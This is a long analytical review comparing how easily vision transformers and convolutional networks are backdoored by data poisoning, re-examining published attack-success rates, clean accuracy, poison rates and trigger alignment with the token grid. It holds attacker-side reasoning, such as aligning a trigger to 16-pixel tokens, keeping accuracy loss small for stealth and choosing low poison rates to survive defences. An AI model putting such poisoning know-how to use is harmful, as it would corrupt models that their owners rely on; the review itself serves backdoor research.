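Moving the trigger square so that it straddled four tokens instead of filling one lowered the attack success rate by 5.2 points on DeiT-T and 2.3 points on DeiT-S, and raised it by 0.9 on ResNet-18 and 0.5 on ResNet-50. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the token grid, which a ResNet doesn't have. Their average attention maps for DeiT-T support this explanation, since attention on the covered patch rises when the square fills one token and hardly changes when it straddles four.

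This changes the ranking of the networks, which Yuan and colleagues don't mention. At (8,8), DeiT-T has the lowest ASR of the four (91.07%), and DeiT-S is half a point below ResNet-50. On these numbers, the transformers are more vulnerable to patches only when the patch matches the grid. An attacker who knows that the victim uses 16-pixel tokens can align the square with the grid. One who pastes it at a random position has only a 1 in 256 chance of matching the grid exactly, and might do no better on a DeiT than on a ResNet.

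The test also changes two things at once, because moving the square to (8,8) takes it off the grid and further from the corner of the picture. Yuan and colleagues didn't test a square at (16,16), which would fill one token again but lie even further from the corner. If its ASR on the DeiTs matched the one at (0,0), the grid would be the cause, and if it matched the one at (8,8), the position would be. The larger squares are a poor substitute. At 24 pixels the square fills one token and covers parts of three others, and at 32 pixels it fills four. DeiT-S gains 2.1 points between those two sizes, as we would expect if the grid were the cause, but DeiT-T gains only 0.4.

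Attention can't fully explain the attacks' success either. Yuan and colleagues' maps show no strong shift of attention towards a blended trigger, yet the blended trigger at alpha 0.04 succeeds on 91% to 95% of pictures with the DeiTs. A transformer can evidently learn a backdoor without one token attracting attention.

### Accuracy on clean pictures

Accuracy on clean pictures, in percent, before and after the poisoned epoch:

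| Network | Before | 16 px at (0,0) | 24 px at (0,0) | 32 px at (0,0) | 16 px at (8,8) | Blend, alpha 0.02 | Blend, alpha 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.10 | 67.89 | 67.53 | 67.79 | 68.38 | 58.68 | 66.30 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 73.18 | 72.90 | 75.19 | 73.25 | 69.16 | 72.82 |
| DeiT-T | 72.02 | 70.82 | 70.79 | 70.91 | 67.62 | 71.38 | 71.78 |
| DeiT-S | 79.71 | 79.15 | 79.12 | 79.18 | 78.32 | 78.86 | 79.31 |

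ResNet-18 loses 10.4 points of clean accuracy to the faint blend and ResNet-50 loses 7.0, while neither DeiT loses as much as one point. An owner who knew ResNet-18's published accuracy would notice the fall from 69.10% to 58.68%, so the ResNets' 95% ASR at alpha 0.02 comes with a loss of accuracy that could reveal the attack. Judged by stealth, the DeiTs are easier to backdoor with patches, and the ResNets lose more accuracy to blends. In the slides for their talk, Yuan and colleagues say that under blending ViTs have lower ASR and lower accuracy on clean pictures, which would make the attack both weak and conspicuous. The claim about accuracy conflicts with their table, where each DeiT ends up more accurate than the ResNet it is paired with by size at both alphas.

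To see why a fainter trigger would do more damage, suppose first that a network's features don't respond to the cartoon at all. One picture in ten then has the wrong label, and training pushes the network towards a probability of about 0.1 for "bullfrog" on every picture, with all other probabilities scaled down to 0.9 of their old value. The top class changes only where its probability was below about 0.11, which is uncommon, so accuracy hardly falls. The DeiTs look like this at alpha 0.02, with a low ASR and almost no loss of accuracy.

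If the features respond to the cartoon imprecisely, some ordinary pictures will produce a similar response by accident, and the network will classify them as bullfrogs. A stronger cartoon is easier to tell apart from ordinary content, so this error should shrink as alpha rises. It does, from 10.4 to 2.8 points on ResNet-18 and from 7.0 to 3.3 on ResNet-50. The paper doesn't report how many clean pictures the poisoned ResNets classify as bullfrogs, which would show whether this explanation is right.

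The poison may not account for all of the loss. The "before" column shows the downloaded networks, and Yuan and colleagues did not run a control with one more epoch of training on clean ImageNet. ResNet-50 also loses about 3 points with three of the squares, and some of that may come from fine-tuning it with these settings.

### Did one learning rate train both families equally?

Yuan and colleagues don't name their optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and the choice matters a lot at their learning rate of 0.00001. Plain gradient descent moves each weight by the learning rate times its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however small its gradient. ResNets normally train by gradient descent with momentum, starting from a rate of about 0.1, and one epoch of that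 at a ten-thousandth of the rate should leave them almost unchanged. But the ResNets lost ten points of accuracy, which suggests an optimiser like Adam. If so, they changed a good deal within the epoch, whereas the DeiTs, whose accuracy barely moved, may have stopped training before they learned the harder trigger.

The paper's own test of poison rates points the same way. With the white square filling token (0,0), the ASR on DeiT-T was:

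| Poison rate | 10% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 96.29% | 95.64% | 95.34% | 94.19% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

When the poisoning rate falls from 2% to 1%, the attack's success rate drops from nearly 100% to that of a clean network. Yet a 1% poisoning rate means about 12,800 poisons, 91% of all the images labelled "bullfrog". Subramanya and colleagues reached a 69.6% success rate on ViT-Base with only 600 poisons, training only the final layer for ten epochs at a learning rate a hundred times higher. Their network was larger and their attack had a single source class, but 12,800 poisons should be enough. The attack more likely fails at 1% because the network is trained too briefly. Backdoors seem to form late and then quickly, and at 1% the single epoch ends before that happens.

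Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied a different attack in *PASTA*, but their results are a useful contrast. They poisoned 1% of ImageNet with a BadNets trigger the size of one token and fine-tuned ViT-Base, for 20 epochs by default, at a learning rate of 0.00002. The ASR was 99.93%. A warping trigger, WaNet, reached 96.65%, so a transformer can learn a faint trigger spread over the whole picture if it trains long enough. (ViT-Base is also larger than DeiT-T and had different pretraining, which may account for part of the difference.) With the BadNets trigger, ViT-Base's clean accuracy fell 7 points, from 77.34% to 70.23%, about as much as ResNet-50's did with the faint blend. Poisoning can therefore lower a transformer's clean accuracy too, and the DeiTs' small losses may be partly due to the short training.

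In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, BadNets fails on the tiny and small ViTs at a 1% poisoning rate, which looks like the same sharp drop in attack success. That paper also attacks CNNs, with 1% as the default rate, but to test a defence rather than compare architectures. Yuan and colleagues ran no CNN at these lower rates, so their test can't show which family needs fewer poisoned images, and at 1% the ranking for patch triggers could well be the reverse of the one at 10%. Their optimised trigger, BadViT, reaches 95.25% attack success on DeiT-T at a 0.2% poisoning rate with the same single epoch, so the drop depends on the trigger as well.

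Measuring the blended attack on all four networks after two, three and ten epochs would show whether the DeiTs resist it or only learn it more slowly. If their ASR at alpha 0.02 reached 95% by the third epoch, the 73-point gap would be mostly a difference in learning speed under one set of training settings.

### Later evidence on the reversal and on alignment

The patch result has some support. Doan and colleagues describe patch attacks as slightly more successful on ViTs than on CNNs, and ViT-Base had a higher BadNets ASR than all three CNNs in the frozen-backbone comparison. The blend result has much less support. Liu and colleagues cite it as established, but their main experiments include neither a blended cartoon nor a CNN, and no later study seems to have repeated the blended comparison on the same networks.

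One result suggests that blends can be less effective than patches on a CNN. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) poisoned CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, and measured an ASR of 100.0% for a patch and 75.9% for a blend. At least some of its experiments used a ResNet-50 to process the pictures. If this one did, the result is the opposite of what Yuan and colleagues found on ResNets, where the blend at 0.04 beat every patch. CLIP is trained very differently, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but they make it unsafe to assume that CNNs are always more vulnerable to blends than to patches.

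The alignment effect has been studied more, mostly by moving a trigger after training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ViT on a random pattern filling the central token, then tested the trigger in each of the 196 token positions. The average ASR was 99.30% when the pattern replaced the pixels and 79.76% when a weaker version was added to them. On a small CNN, a 3-by-3 trigger stopped working after a shift of a few pixels, and the average ASR over all positions was around 10%, which is chance on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

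The large difference between these results may not come from architecture alone, because the two tests weren't alike. The CNN had three convolutional layers and started from random weights, and its trigger moved one pixel at a time. The ViT was pretrained, and its trigger moved 16 pixels at a time, so it always stayed on the patch grid. A transformer applies the same weights to every patch, so an aligned trigger produces the same token content wherever it lands, and only the position information differs. The experiment didn't test a shift of 8 pixels, which would have been the hard case. The ViT's tolerance to shifts also isn't general. In the same paper's main comparison, the BadNets patch that reached 99.93% in its trained position averaged 1.17% over all positions on ImageNet. A patch that worked only in its trained position would have averaged 0.5%. The trained position may be the reason,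 since a weak pattern trained in the top left corner worked only along its own row and column.

Deng and Zhou (2024) found the same pattern in *One Pixel is All I Need*, using a white square of 4 by 4 pixels. When a model was trained with the square in the bottom right corner of the last token, the square also triggered the backdoor from the same corner of other tokens, more reliably in ViTs than in CNNs. To find where inside a token the trigger works best, they trained a ViT on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison and moved the square down the diagonal one pixel at a time. The ASR was 93.51% with the square at the token's upper left corner, 99.51% in the middle and 96.32% at the lower right.

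The square stays inside one token in all 13 of those positions, so the experiment tests the trigger's position within a token, not the straddling that Yuan and colleagues tested. The results are also noisy. The ASR one pixel to either side of the middle was 96.56% and 97.08%, about 3 points lower than at the middle, and a smooth preference for the centre would not produce so sharp a peak. Deng and Zhou warn that the training results are unstable and advise repeating them. The gaps between DeiTs and ResNets on patches are about the same size as this scatter.

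Deng and Zhou also found that many of the pictures on which the attack fails have pixels near the trigger that resemble it. Clean training pictures with similar pixels keep their true labels, which teaches the network to ignore a white area in some surroundings. A contrasting border around the square raised the ASR. Some of the 1% to 9% of failures in Yuan and colleagues' patch experiments may be pictures with a white background, where a white square in the corner changes little or nothing. That would limit the ASR on any architecture.

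The clearest evidence that alignment with the patch grid matters comes from adversarial patches, which an attacker computes to fool a clean network. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), a patch fitted to one position of DeiT-tiny still fooled the network on 29.15% of images after a shift of 16 pixels along one axis, but on only 2.54% after a shift of one pixel. For ResNet-18, both figures were below 0.5%. Computing the patch at random positions off the grid reduced the fooling rate on DeiT-small from 61.5% to 47.9%, still higher than on the ResNet. By contrast, in Yuan and colleagues' backdoor experiments, moving the square off the grid was enough to erase the DeiTs' greater vulnerability.

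*TrojViT* (2022), an attack paper, goes further and claims that a trigger's position hardly matters for CNNs but makes a huge difference for ViTs. Liu and colleagues' results on a small CNN seem to contradict the claim about CNNs. Both can be right if *TrojViT* means a trigger that stays where the network learned it, as in Yuan and colleagues' test, because Liu and colleagues moved theirs after training. Even so, "huge" overstates the difference of 2 to 5 points that Yuan and colleagues measured on the DeiTs.

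## Full fine-tuning on small image datasets at poison rates from 0.1% to 10%

Yuan and colleagues trained for only one epoch, which may have been too short for the DeiTs to learn a faint trigger. Doan and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on small images and found that 50 epochs were enough to implant a backdoor. They used CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels).

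The study compared two transformers, ViT and DeiT, with three CNNs. VGG11 and ResNet-18 are small and old, while BiT (Big Transfer) is a scaled-up ResNet pretrained on very large datasets for others to fine-tune. The paper reports that all five networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k. That may not be exact, since DeiT was designed to train without such a large dataset, and the usual public weights for VGG11 and ResNet-18 come from training on the 1,000-class ImageNet.

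### A patch and a warp on five networks

The patch trigger was a small square in the bottom right corner, and the invisible trigger was WaNet's warp. Both attacks relabelled the poisoned pictures as the target class. The ASRs, in percent, from Doan and colleagues:

| Network | BadNets, CIFAR-10 | BadNets, GTSRB | BadNets, TinyImageNet | WaNet, CIFAR-10 | WaNet, GTSRB | WaNet, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
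| ViT | 98.47 | 96.46 | 98.02 | 99.98 | 99.74 | 99.99 |
| DeiT | 97.82 | 95.62 | 95.77 | 99.99 | 98.27 | 98.53 |
| VGG11 | 96.95 | 91.21 | 88.57 | 99.71 | 99.48 | 99.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 97.17 | 94.33 | 96.16 | 99.92 | 99.74 | 99.98 |
| BiT | 97.09 | 94.77 | 96.94 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 99.99 |

The paper reports attack success rates above 96% for the transformers on every dataset, but this slightly overstates DeiT's rate under BadNets. The paper also claims that patch attacks succeed slightly more often on transformers, but this depends on which CNN they are compared with.

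BiT is the most useful of the three convolutional networks to compare with ViT because its clean accuracy is closest. On TinyImageNet, with BadNets poison in the training set, ViT classifies 86% of clean images correctly, BiT 81%, ResNet-18 69% and VGG11 62%. On CIFAR-10, BiT is within half a point of ViT. A gap in ASR between ViT and VGG11 could come from the architecture, but also from size or better pretrained features.

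Under BadNets, ViT's attack success rate is higher than BiT's by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 1.7 on GTSRB and 1.1 on TinyImageNet. These gaps are between 0.4 and 0.7 in log-odds, about the size of DeiT-S's lead over ResNet-50 on Yuan and colleagues' aligned 16-pixel square. DeiT's rate is less than a point above BiT's on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but on TinyImageNet it is 1.2 points below BiT's and 0.4 below ResNet-18's. Averaged over the three datasets, DeiT's rate is 96.40% and BiT's is 96.27%.

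DeiT has almost the same architecture as ViT and differs mainly in how it was trained. Yet on TinyImageNet their attack success rates (ASR) differ by 2.25 points, twice the gap between ViT and BiT, a CNN. So the choice of pretrained transformer affects ASR as much as the choice between a transformer and a good CNN does.

The test set also includes pictures that already belong to the target class, as a later experiment shows. When Doan and colleagues filtered out the poison and retrained, ViT's ASR fell to 10.01% on CIFAR-10 and 0.51% on TinyImageNet, almost exactly the share of one class in ten and one in 200. So 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures count as successes when classified correctly, whatever the trigger does. If all 1,000 were, ViT's 153 failures and BiT's 291 fall among the other 9,000 pictures, and the ASRs on those pictures are 98.3% and 96.8%. The gap widens slightly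 to 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.2. This difference is real for these two trained networks, but another training run might not reproduce it.

The order changes under WaNet. BiT has or ties for the highest ASR on every dataset, and DeiT has the lowest on GTSRB and TinyImageNet, below even VGG11. The warp fails on 147 of 10,000 TinyImageNet images with DeiT, and on one each with ViT and BiT. DeiT's results alone would suggest that transformers resist the warp, but ViT's support no conclusion because ViT, ResNet-18 and BiT all have ASRs near 100%.

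Clean accuracy separates the networks better than WaNet's success rates do:

| Network | BadNets, CIFAR-10 | BadNets, GTSRB | BadNets, TinyImageNet | WaNet, CIFAR-10 | WaNet, GTSRB | WaNet, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 98.93 | 98.68 | 86.46 | 97.88 | 99.08 | 77.48 |
| DeiT | 98.82 | 98.55 | 87.76 | 97.92 | 97.55 | 83.90 |
| VGG11 | 93.44 | 98.05 | 61.94 | 95.06 | 98.75 | 64.96 |
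| ResNet-18 | 96.77 | 98.86 | 68.67 | 96.31 | 99.28 | 68.23 |
| BiT | 98.51 | 98.71 | 80.99 | 97.85 | 99.23 | 75.90 |

On TinyImageNet, ViT is 9 points less accurate with WaNet poison than with BadNets poison, so Doan and colleagues' description of backdoored transformers as similar in accuracy to clean ones can't be right for both attacks. The ViT they retrained on filtered data reached 85.57%, which points to WaNet's warp as the cause of the drop. In the same comparison, BiT loses 5 points, DeiT 4 and ResNet-18 less than half a point. The WaNet attack on ViT has an ASR of 99.99%, but an owner who knew what accuracy a fine-tuned ViT usually reaches on this dataset would have good reason to suspect the model.

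Doan and colleagues ran two more attacks, SinglePixel, which uses a one-pixel patch, and ReFool, which mixes a faint reflection of another picture into the whole image. ReFool is the closest attack in this study to the blended cartoon trigger that DeiTs resisted in Yuan and colleagues' work. Doan and colleagues say only that the results were similar to those of the other attacks. If so, ViT and DeiT easily learned a faint full-image overlay when they had enough training, which would be evidence against transformers being generally resistant to blended triggers.

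### One poison rate is one point on a curve

The paper gives its poison rate only as "less than 10%", which on CIFAR-10 means fewer than 5,000 poisoned images. The ASRs are near 100%, so the rate was probably well above the minimum at which the attacks work. If so, the comparison can't show which network can be backdoored with fewer poisoned images.

A simple model makes the problem visible. Let r be the poison rate, h the rate at which the ASR reaches 50%, and k a number that says how steeply the curve rises:

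ASR = rᵏ / (rᵏ + hᵏ)

In an invented example, network A has h = 0.3% and k = 2, and network B has h = 1% and k = 4. A's curve starts rising at a lower poison rate than B's but climbs more slowly.

| Poison rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on A | 10.0% | 73.5% | 91.7% | 99.64% | 99.91% |
| ASR on B | 0.01% | 5.9% | 50.0% | 99.84% | 99.99% |

At a 10% poison rate, B would appear more susceptible than A, but its ASR is less than a tenth of a percentage point higher (though the gap is more than two in log-odds). At 1%, A's ASR is 42 points higher. To reach an ASR of 90% on CIFAR-10, an attacker needs about 450 poisoned images with A and 870 with B. Real curves don't have to follow this formula, and Yuan and colleagues' curve for DeiT-T, which drops sharply between 2% and 1%, is far steeper than either.

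The gradients during training explain such abrupt changes. Wu and colleagues recorded them in PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, as it learned a blended trigger on CIFAR-10. Poisoned images produce larger gradients than clean ones, and these gradients point in more consistent directions because the images all have the same label. At a poison rate of 0.1%, there are still too few poisoned images to dominate the updates. At higher rates they dominate early in training, and the network learns the trigger before it has learned most of the real classes.

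Low poison rates also matter to attackers because heavy poisoning is easier to undo. In the same benchmark, after defences fine-tuned the CNN on a little clean data, the attack success rate first rose with the poison rate and then dropped sharply. An attacker who expects the victim to use such a defence may well prefer a poison rate of 1% over 10%.

Results are also noisier at low poison rates. Wu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which images to poison. Most of them gave similar ASRs at 10%, but the choice made a clear difference at 1%. A gap between a transformer and a CNN at 1%, measured with one draw of poisons each, is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference than the same gap at 10%.

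### BackdoorBench's five poison rates

BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues, is the largest attempt to measure such curves. They ran 12 attacks at poison rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% on CIFAR-100 and the three datasets that Doan and colleagues used. They tested PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ViT-B/16 (a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches) and ConvNeXt-tiny, a CNN that borrows many design choices from transformers.

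The same rate means very different things on two of these datasets. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class and TinyImageNet has 500. If every poison comes from outside the target class, the numbers are:

| Poison rate | Poisons, CIFAR-10 | Share of target label | Poisons, TinyImageNet | Share of target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.0% | 100 | 16.7% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 4.8% | 500 | 50.0% |
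| 1% | 500 | 9.1% | 1,000 | 66.7% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 33.3% | 5,000 | 90.9% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 50.0% | 10,000 | 95.2% |

The lowest poison rate in the CIFAR-10 sweep is a much harder test for the attacker than Subramanya and colleagues' experiment, even though their stated rate was half as high.

The clean accuracies of the four networks after ordinary training, in percent:

| Dataset | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG19-BN | ConvNeXt-tiny | ViT-B/16 |
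|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.65 | 92.09 | 92.4 | 96.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.97 | 66.48 | 73.46 | 84.59 |
| GTSRB | 98.11 | 98.01 | 97.60 | 98.84 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.81 | 44.94 | 66.11 | 76.98 |

The ViT is 11 points more accurate than the best CNN on both CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which suggests that it started from pretrained weights. None of the three CNNs can serve the same purpose as BiT in Doan and colleagues' comparison. ConvNeXt-tiny has a more modern design than PreAct-ResNet18 but does worse on CIFAR-10.

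The paper's main text gives no success rates for the ViT. It compares five attacks on the three CNNs, and the full results are on the benchmark's website. The blended trigger works about equally well on all three CNNs. BadNets does best on VGG19-BN, while the triggers that vary by image (WaNet and two others) generally do worst on VGG19-BN, which the paper links to that network's lack of residual connections.

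In Subramanya and colleagues' study, a frozen VGG16 was the CNN most vulnerable to the patch attack and least vulnerable to the warping attack. Doan and colleagues' VGG11 also had the lowest ASR of their three CNNs under WaNet, a warping attack, but it had the lowest under BadNets, a patch attack, as well. In both studies, ASR varies too much among CNNs for a single value to represent them in a comparison with a ViT.

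BackdoorBench uses strong triggers. *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), from the benchmark's first edition, lists a white 3 by 3 pixel square in the bottom right corner for BadNets and a Hello Kitty picture at alpha 0.2 for the blended attack. That alpha is five to ten times what Yuan and colleagues used in training, so the benchmark can't confirm or refute their result on faint overlays. The first edition tested only CNNs, trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with gradient descent and momentum.

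### How often the attacks fail on the benchmark's ViTs

The trained networks are public, and Karayalçin and colleagues used them to study how ViTs represent a trigger internally. They chose ViT-B/16 networks with poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, leaving out the two lower rates because attacks at those rates generally failed. At 1%, some networks had an ASR of only about 40% to 70%.

Thirty-three of the networks had an ASR of at least 90%, and these averaged 97.7%. The number of networks that reached this threshold is a better measure of how easy the ViT is to backdoor than their average ASR, which leaves out the attacks that did badly. For CIFAR-10, the paper names six attacks, which at three rates makes 18 networks if all were available, and 12 reached the threshold. For TinyImageNet, it names three attacks, and 8 of 9 networks reached the threshold. For CIFAR-100, it names four attacks,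 which would make at most 12 networks, but 13 reached the threshold. The list of attacks must be incomplete, so these fractions are rough.

These results fit the differences in class size. At a 1% poison rate, CIFAR-10 has 500 poisoned images, which make up 9% of the images with the target label. TinyImageNet has 1,000, which make up two thirds. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues' ViT-Base learned BadNets almost perfectly at 1%, but that rate meant some 12,800 poisoned images. A ViT that fails to learn the backdoor at 1% on CIFAR-10 was trained on about a twenty-fifth as many.

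The benchmark's ViT is hard to backdoor with several attacks at low poison rates, but neither paper shows whether the CNNs are any easier. Karayalçin and colleagues tested only transformers, and Wu and colleagues left the ViT out of their comparison. The website offers the poisoned images and the trained network for each combination of dataset, architecture, attack and poison rate, so someone could make the comparison without training anything. Until then, an ASR of 40% to 70% at a 1% poison rate shows that the ViT's curve is still rising there, but not whether it is above or below a CNN's.

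The low-frequency attack, one of the benchmark's invisible triggers, is made by smoothing the fine detail out of a single perturbation that fools a clean network on many pictures. Its ASR was always under 5% on the available ViTs, and Karayalçin and colleagues dropped it. PreAct-ResNet18 seems to have learned the trigger, because Wu and colleagues count it among those that generalise well on that network at a 10% poison rate.

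If that contrast holds up, it is evidence against the idea that transformers resist blended triggers because they respond less to fine detail, since this trigger has hardly any. But the contrast could have other explanations. The perturbation depends on the network used to compute it, so one computed on a CNN might be a poor trigger for a ViT. An error in setting up the attack for this one architecture could also explain why its ASR never exceeds 5% at any poison rate.

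The backdoored ViTs also lose accuracy. The 33 networks with successful backdoors average 95.4% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, 78.6% on CIFAR-100 and 70.7% on TinyImageNet, about 1, 6 and 6 points below the clean accuracies in the benchmark's table. These averages include both data poisoning and attacks in which the attacker controls the whole training, and there is no matching average for the CNNs. Still, the losses resemble those of Doan and colleagues' ViT under WaNet and Liu and colleagues' ViT-Base under BadNets.

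Karayalçin and colleagues also fine-tuned two other pretrained transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, on TinyImageNet at a poison rate of 10%. Swin-S computes attention inside small windows of the image instead of across the whole of it. They trained for 5 epochs with BadNets and 20 with WaNet to get ASRs high enough for their purposes. Even with 10,000 poisons, then, transformers seem to take much longer to learn WaNet's warp than BadNets' patch, which is what one would expect if Yuan and colleagues stopped training their DeiTs too early. Karayalçin and colleagues trained no CNN on the same schedule, so CNNs may need the extra epochs too.

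### Small pictures enlarged for the transformer

CIFAR-10 and GTSRB images are 32 by 32 pixels in these benchmarks. A ViT with 16-pixel patches would cut such an image into four tokens, too few to work with, and the usual pretrained weights are made for 224 by 224 pixels. Researchers therefore enlarge the images. For example, *Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion* (2024) resizes them to 224 by 224 for ViT and DeiT. Wu and colleagues don't state their ViT's input size, but they almost certainly enlarged the images too, because 96.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be very surprising with four tokens.

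Their software adds the trigger to the dataset before the images reach any network, so enlarging an image from 32 to 224 pixels also enlarges the trigger by a factor of 7. The 3-pixel white square becomes 21 pixels wide. In the bottom right corner, it covers all of the last token and extends 5 pixels beyond it to the left and above, covering 31% of each of those two neighboring tokens and 10% of the one diagonally between them.

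The enlarged trigger still covers 0.9% of the image, the same share as for a CNN that takes the original 32 by 32 pixels. However, the CNN's trigger is nine pixels, exactly the size of one 3-by-3 filter, while the ViT's fills one whole token with white and covers part of three neighbouring tokens. Filling a whole token was the alignment that worked best against Yuan and colleagues' DeiTs. A higher BadNets ASR for a ViT on CIFAR-10 could therefore reflect the enlargement as much as the attention layers.

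Data augmentation complicates this further, because many training recipes shift each picture by a few pixels at random. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, PreAct-ResNet18 learned the BadNets trigger more slowly than the clean pictures, the opposite of what usually happens with backdoors. They suspect that such a small patch doesn't survive the augmentation. If the ViT's training also shifts the small pictures before enlarging them, a one-pixel shift becomes seven pixels. When the white square moves one pixel up and to the left, it covers parts of four tokens and fills none of them. The ViT then learns from a mixture of aligned and misaligned triggers, and the trigger's size alone isn't enough to tell which case the reported ASR represents.

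On TinyImageNet the factor is only 3.5, so a 3-pixel square would become 10.5 pixels wide and fit inside one token, but the benchmark uses a larger trigger on that dataset. Wu and colleagues credit the larger size for the BadNets ASR recovering there after it dropped on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. Their result is from a CNN, and it shows that a larger trigger alone can change the ASR substantially.

Enlargement changes the invisible triggers too. At 32 by 32 pixels, a blended cartoon can have detail that alternates from one pixel to the next. After a sevenfold enlargement, the finest detail is 7 pixels wide, so the ViT receives a smooth version of a pattern that is sharp for the CNN. Yuan and colleagues blended their cartoon into full-size ImageNet pictures, so all networks received the same fine detail. A blended attack that works on a ViT on CIFAR-10 doesn't contradict their result, because its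 trigger is both coarser and stronger. A WaNet warp that moves content by half a pixel moves it by 3.5 pixels after enlargement.

Either of two controls would separate the effects. The first is to run the CNNs on the enlarged pictures too, which would give all networks the same trigger but take more computation. The second is to train a ViT with 4-pixel patches on the original pictures, which makes 64 tokens and leaves the corner square inside one of them. That ViT couldn't use the standard pretrained weights without changes, and would be much less accurate if trained from scratch. Doan and colleagues' main text doesn't give input sizes for any of their five networks, so this effect may account for some of the ViT's lead of 1 to 2 points over BiT.

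## What attack papers report when they test both architectures

White squares, faint cartoons and warps are simple triggers that are not fitted to a particular victim network. Many newer attack papers optimise the trigger against a network and report success rates close to 100% on several victims. These papers are written to show that an attack works, and few are designed to compare architectures. Their tables still include results for many transformers and some CNNs, often at much lower poison rates than the simple triggers need.

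### Attacks measured only on transformers

After comparing basic triggers, Yuan and colleagues tested BadViT, whose trigger is a square optimised to draw the victim model's attention. With 10% poison and one epoch of training, the ASR was 100.00% on three sizes of DeiT and three of LeViT, a transformer whose first layers are convolutions. The table's caption mentions CNNs, but neither the table nor the main text gives a CNN result for the optimised trigger. The optimisation maximises the attention that one token receives, so it can't fit a trigger to a ResNet, which doesn't compute attention. Yuan and colleagues could still have pasted the DeiT trigger into a ResNet's training pictures to see whether a CNN learns it as easily.

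BadViT shows that attack success depends heavily on the trigger pattern. At a poison rate of 1%, where the white square failed on DeiT-T, the optimised square had an ASR of 100.00%. By contrast, the choice between a DeiT and a ResNet changed the white square's ASR by only a few points.

BadViT is also relevant to the suspicion that the DeiTs lost little clean accuracy only because their training was so short. DeiT-S lost 0.5 points of clean accuracy after one epoch of BadViT training and 7.3 points after ten. Yuan and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting to the target class. They didn't run ten epochs on clean data, so part of the loss may come from the extra training itself.

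Deng and Zhou changed only one pixel per image, making it black or white to contrast with the surrounding patch. After one epoch on ImageNet, the attack success rate (ASR) on ViT-Base was 98.69% at a poison rate of 10%, 95.39% at 1%, 90.27% at 0.5% and 87.31% at 0.2%. Even the lowest rate is about 2,560 poisoned images, roughly twice the number of genuine images in the target class. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 100% even at a poison rate of 0.4%, or 200 poisoned images.

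In their abstract, Deng and Zhou claim success on all validation images at an extremely low poison rate. That result comes from a search in which an attacker with full access to the network tries different pixel positions and values on each picture until one works, usually within 1,000 attempts. The search succeeded on 100% of pictures at every poison rate. The ordinary ASR, which allows one attempt per picture, is the figure to compare with other studies. Deng and Zhou don't report the same search on a clean network, so it's unclear how much of the 100% is due to the backdoor. Probably most of it is, because an earlier one-pixel attack they cite fooled a clean network on only 16.04% of ImageNet pictures, even with any wrong class counted as a success.

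The clean accuracies are hard to interpret too. ViT-Small rose from 72.47% before the attack to 79.10% after it. Poisoning doesn't raise clean accuracy by 6.6 points, so the extra epoch of training or a change in preprocessing must have helped, and that gain could hide any damage from the backdoor.

Deng and Zhou compared CNNs with ViTs using their white 4-by-4 square instead of the one-pixel trigger. Besides moving the square, they varied its brightness at test time from black to white. The ViTs had a higher ASR than the CNNs throughout, and even a black square often activated the backdoor. This measures how well a backdoor tolerates a changed trigger, but not which network learns the original trigger from fewer poisoned images.

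Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *MEGATRON*, developed a clean-label attack from the hidden-trigger method and tested it on three transformers. They fitted the trigger to a ViT-Base and used DeiT as the default victim. The ASRs, in percent, for one source class and one target class:

| Victim | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 96.03 | 96.25 | 96.19 | 96.36 |
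| ViT-Small | 81.03 | 89.30 | 87.18 | 92.31 |
| CaiT | 88.01 | 80.14 | 78.99 | 91.34 |

On CIFAR-100, the ASR is 17 points higher on DeiT than on CaiT, so a CNN with an ASR of 88% would look more robust than DeiT and less robust than CaiT. The ranking of the transformers also varies. CaiT was the easiest network to backdoor with the original hidden-trigger attack on frozen backbones, but here it has the lowest ASR on GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

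### Eminence on three CNNs and three transformers

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, ran one attack on both families. Their trigger, Eminence, is a pattern blended over the whole picture and optimised to give all triggered pictures similar features. They poisoned 0.01% of the training pictures, which is five in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and ten in TinyImageNet. They attacked three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG13-BN) and three transformers (ViT, SimpleViT and CCT, a compact transformer that starts with convolutions).

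Feng and colleagues tested three levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker tunes the trigger on the victim's own architecture, on a different architecture with similar data, or on a different architecture with different data. Averaged over the three networks, three datasets and both dirty-label and clean-label poisoning, their ASRs are:

| Trigger tuned on | CNNs, mean | CNNs, lowest | Transformers, mean | Transformers, lowest |
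|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's architecture | 99.1% | 94.3% | 99.1% | 93.8% |
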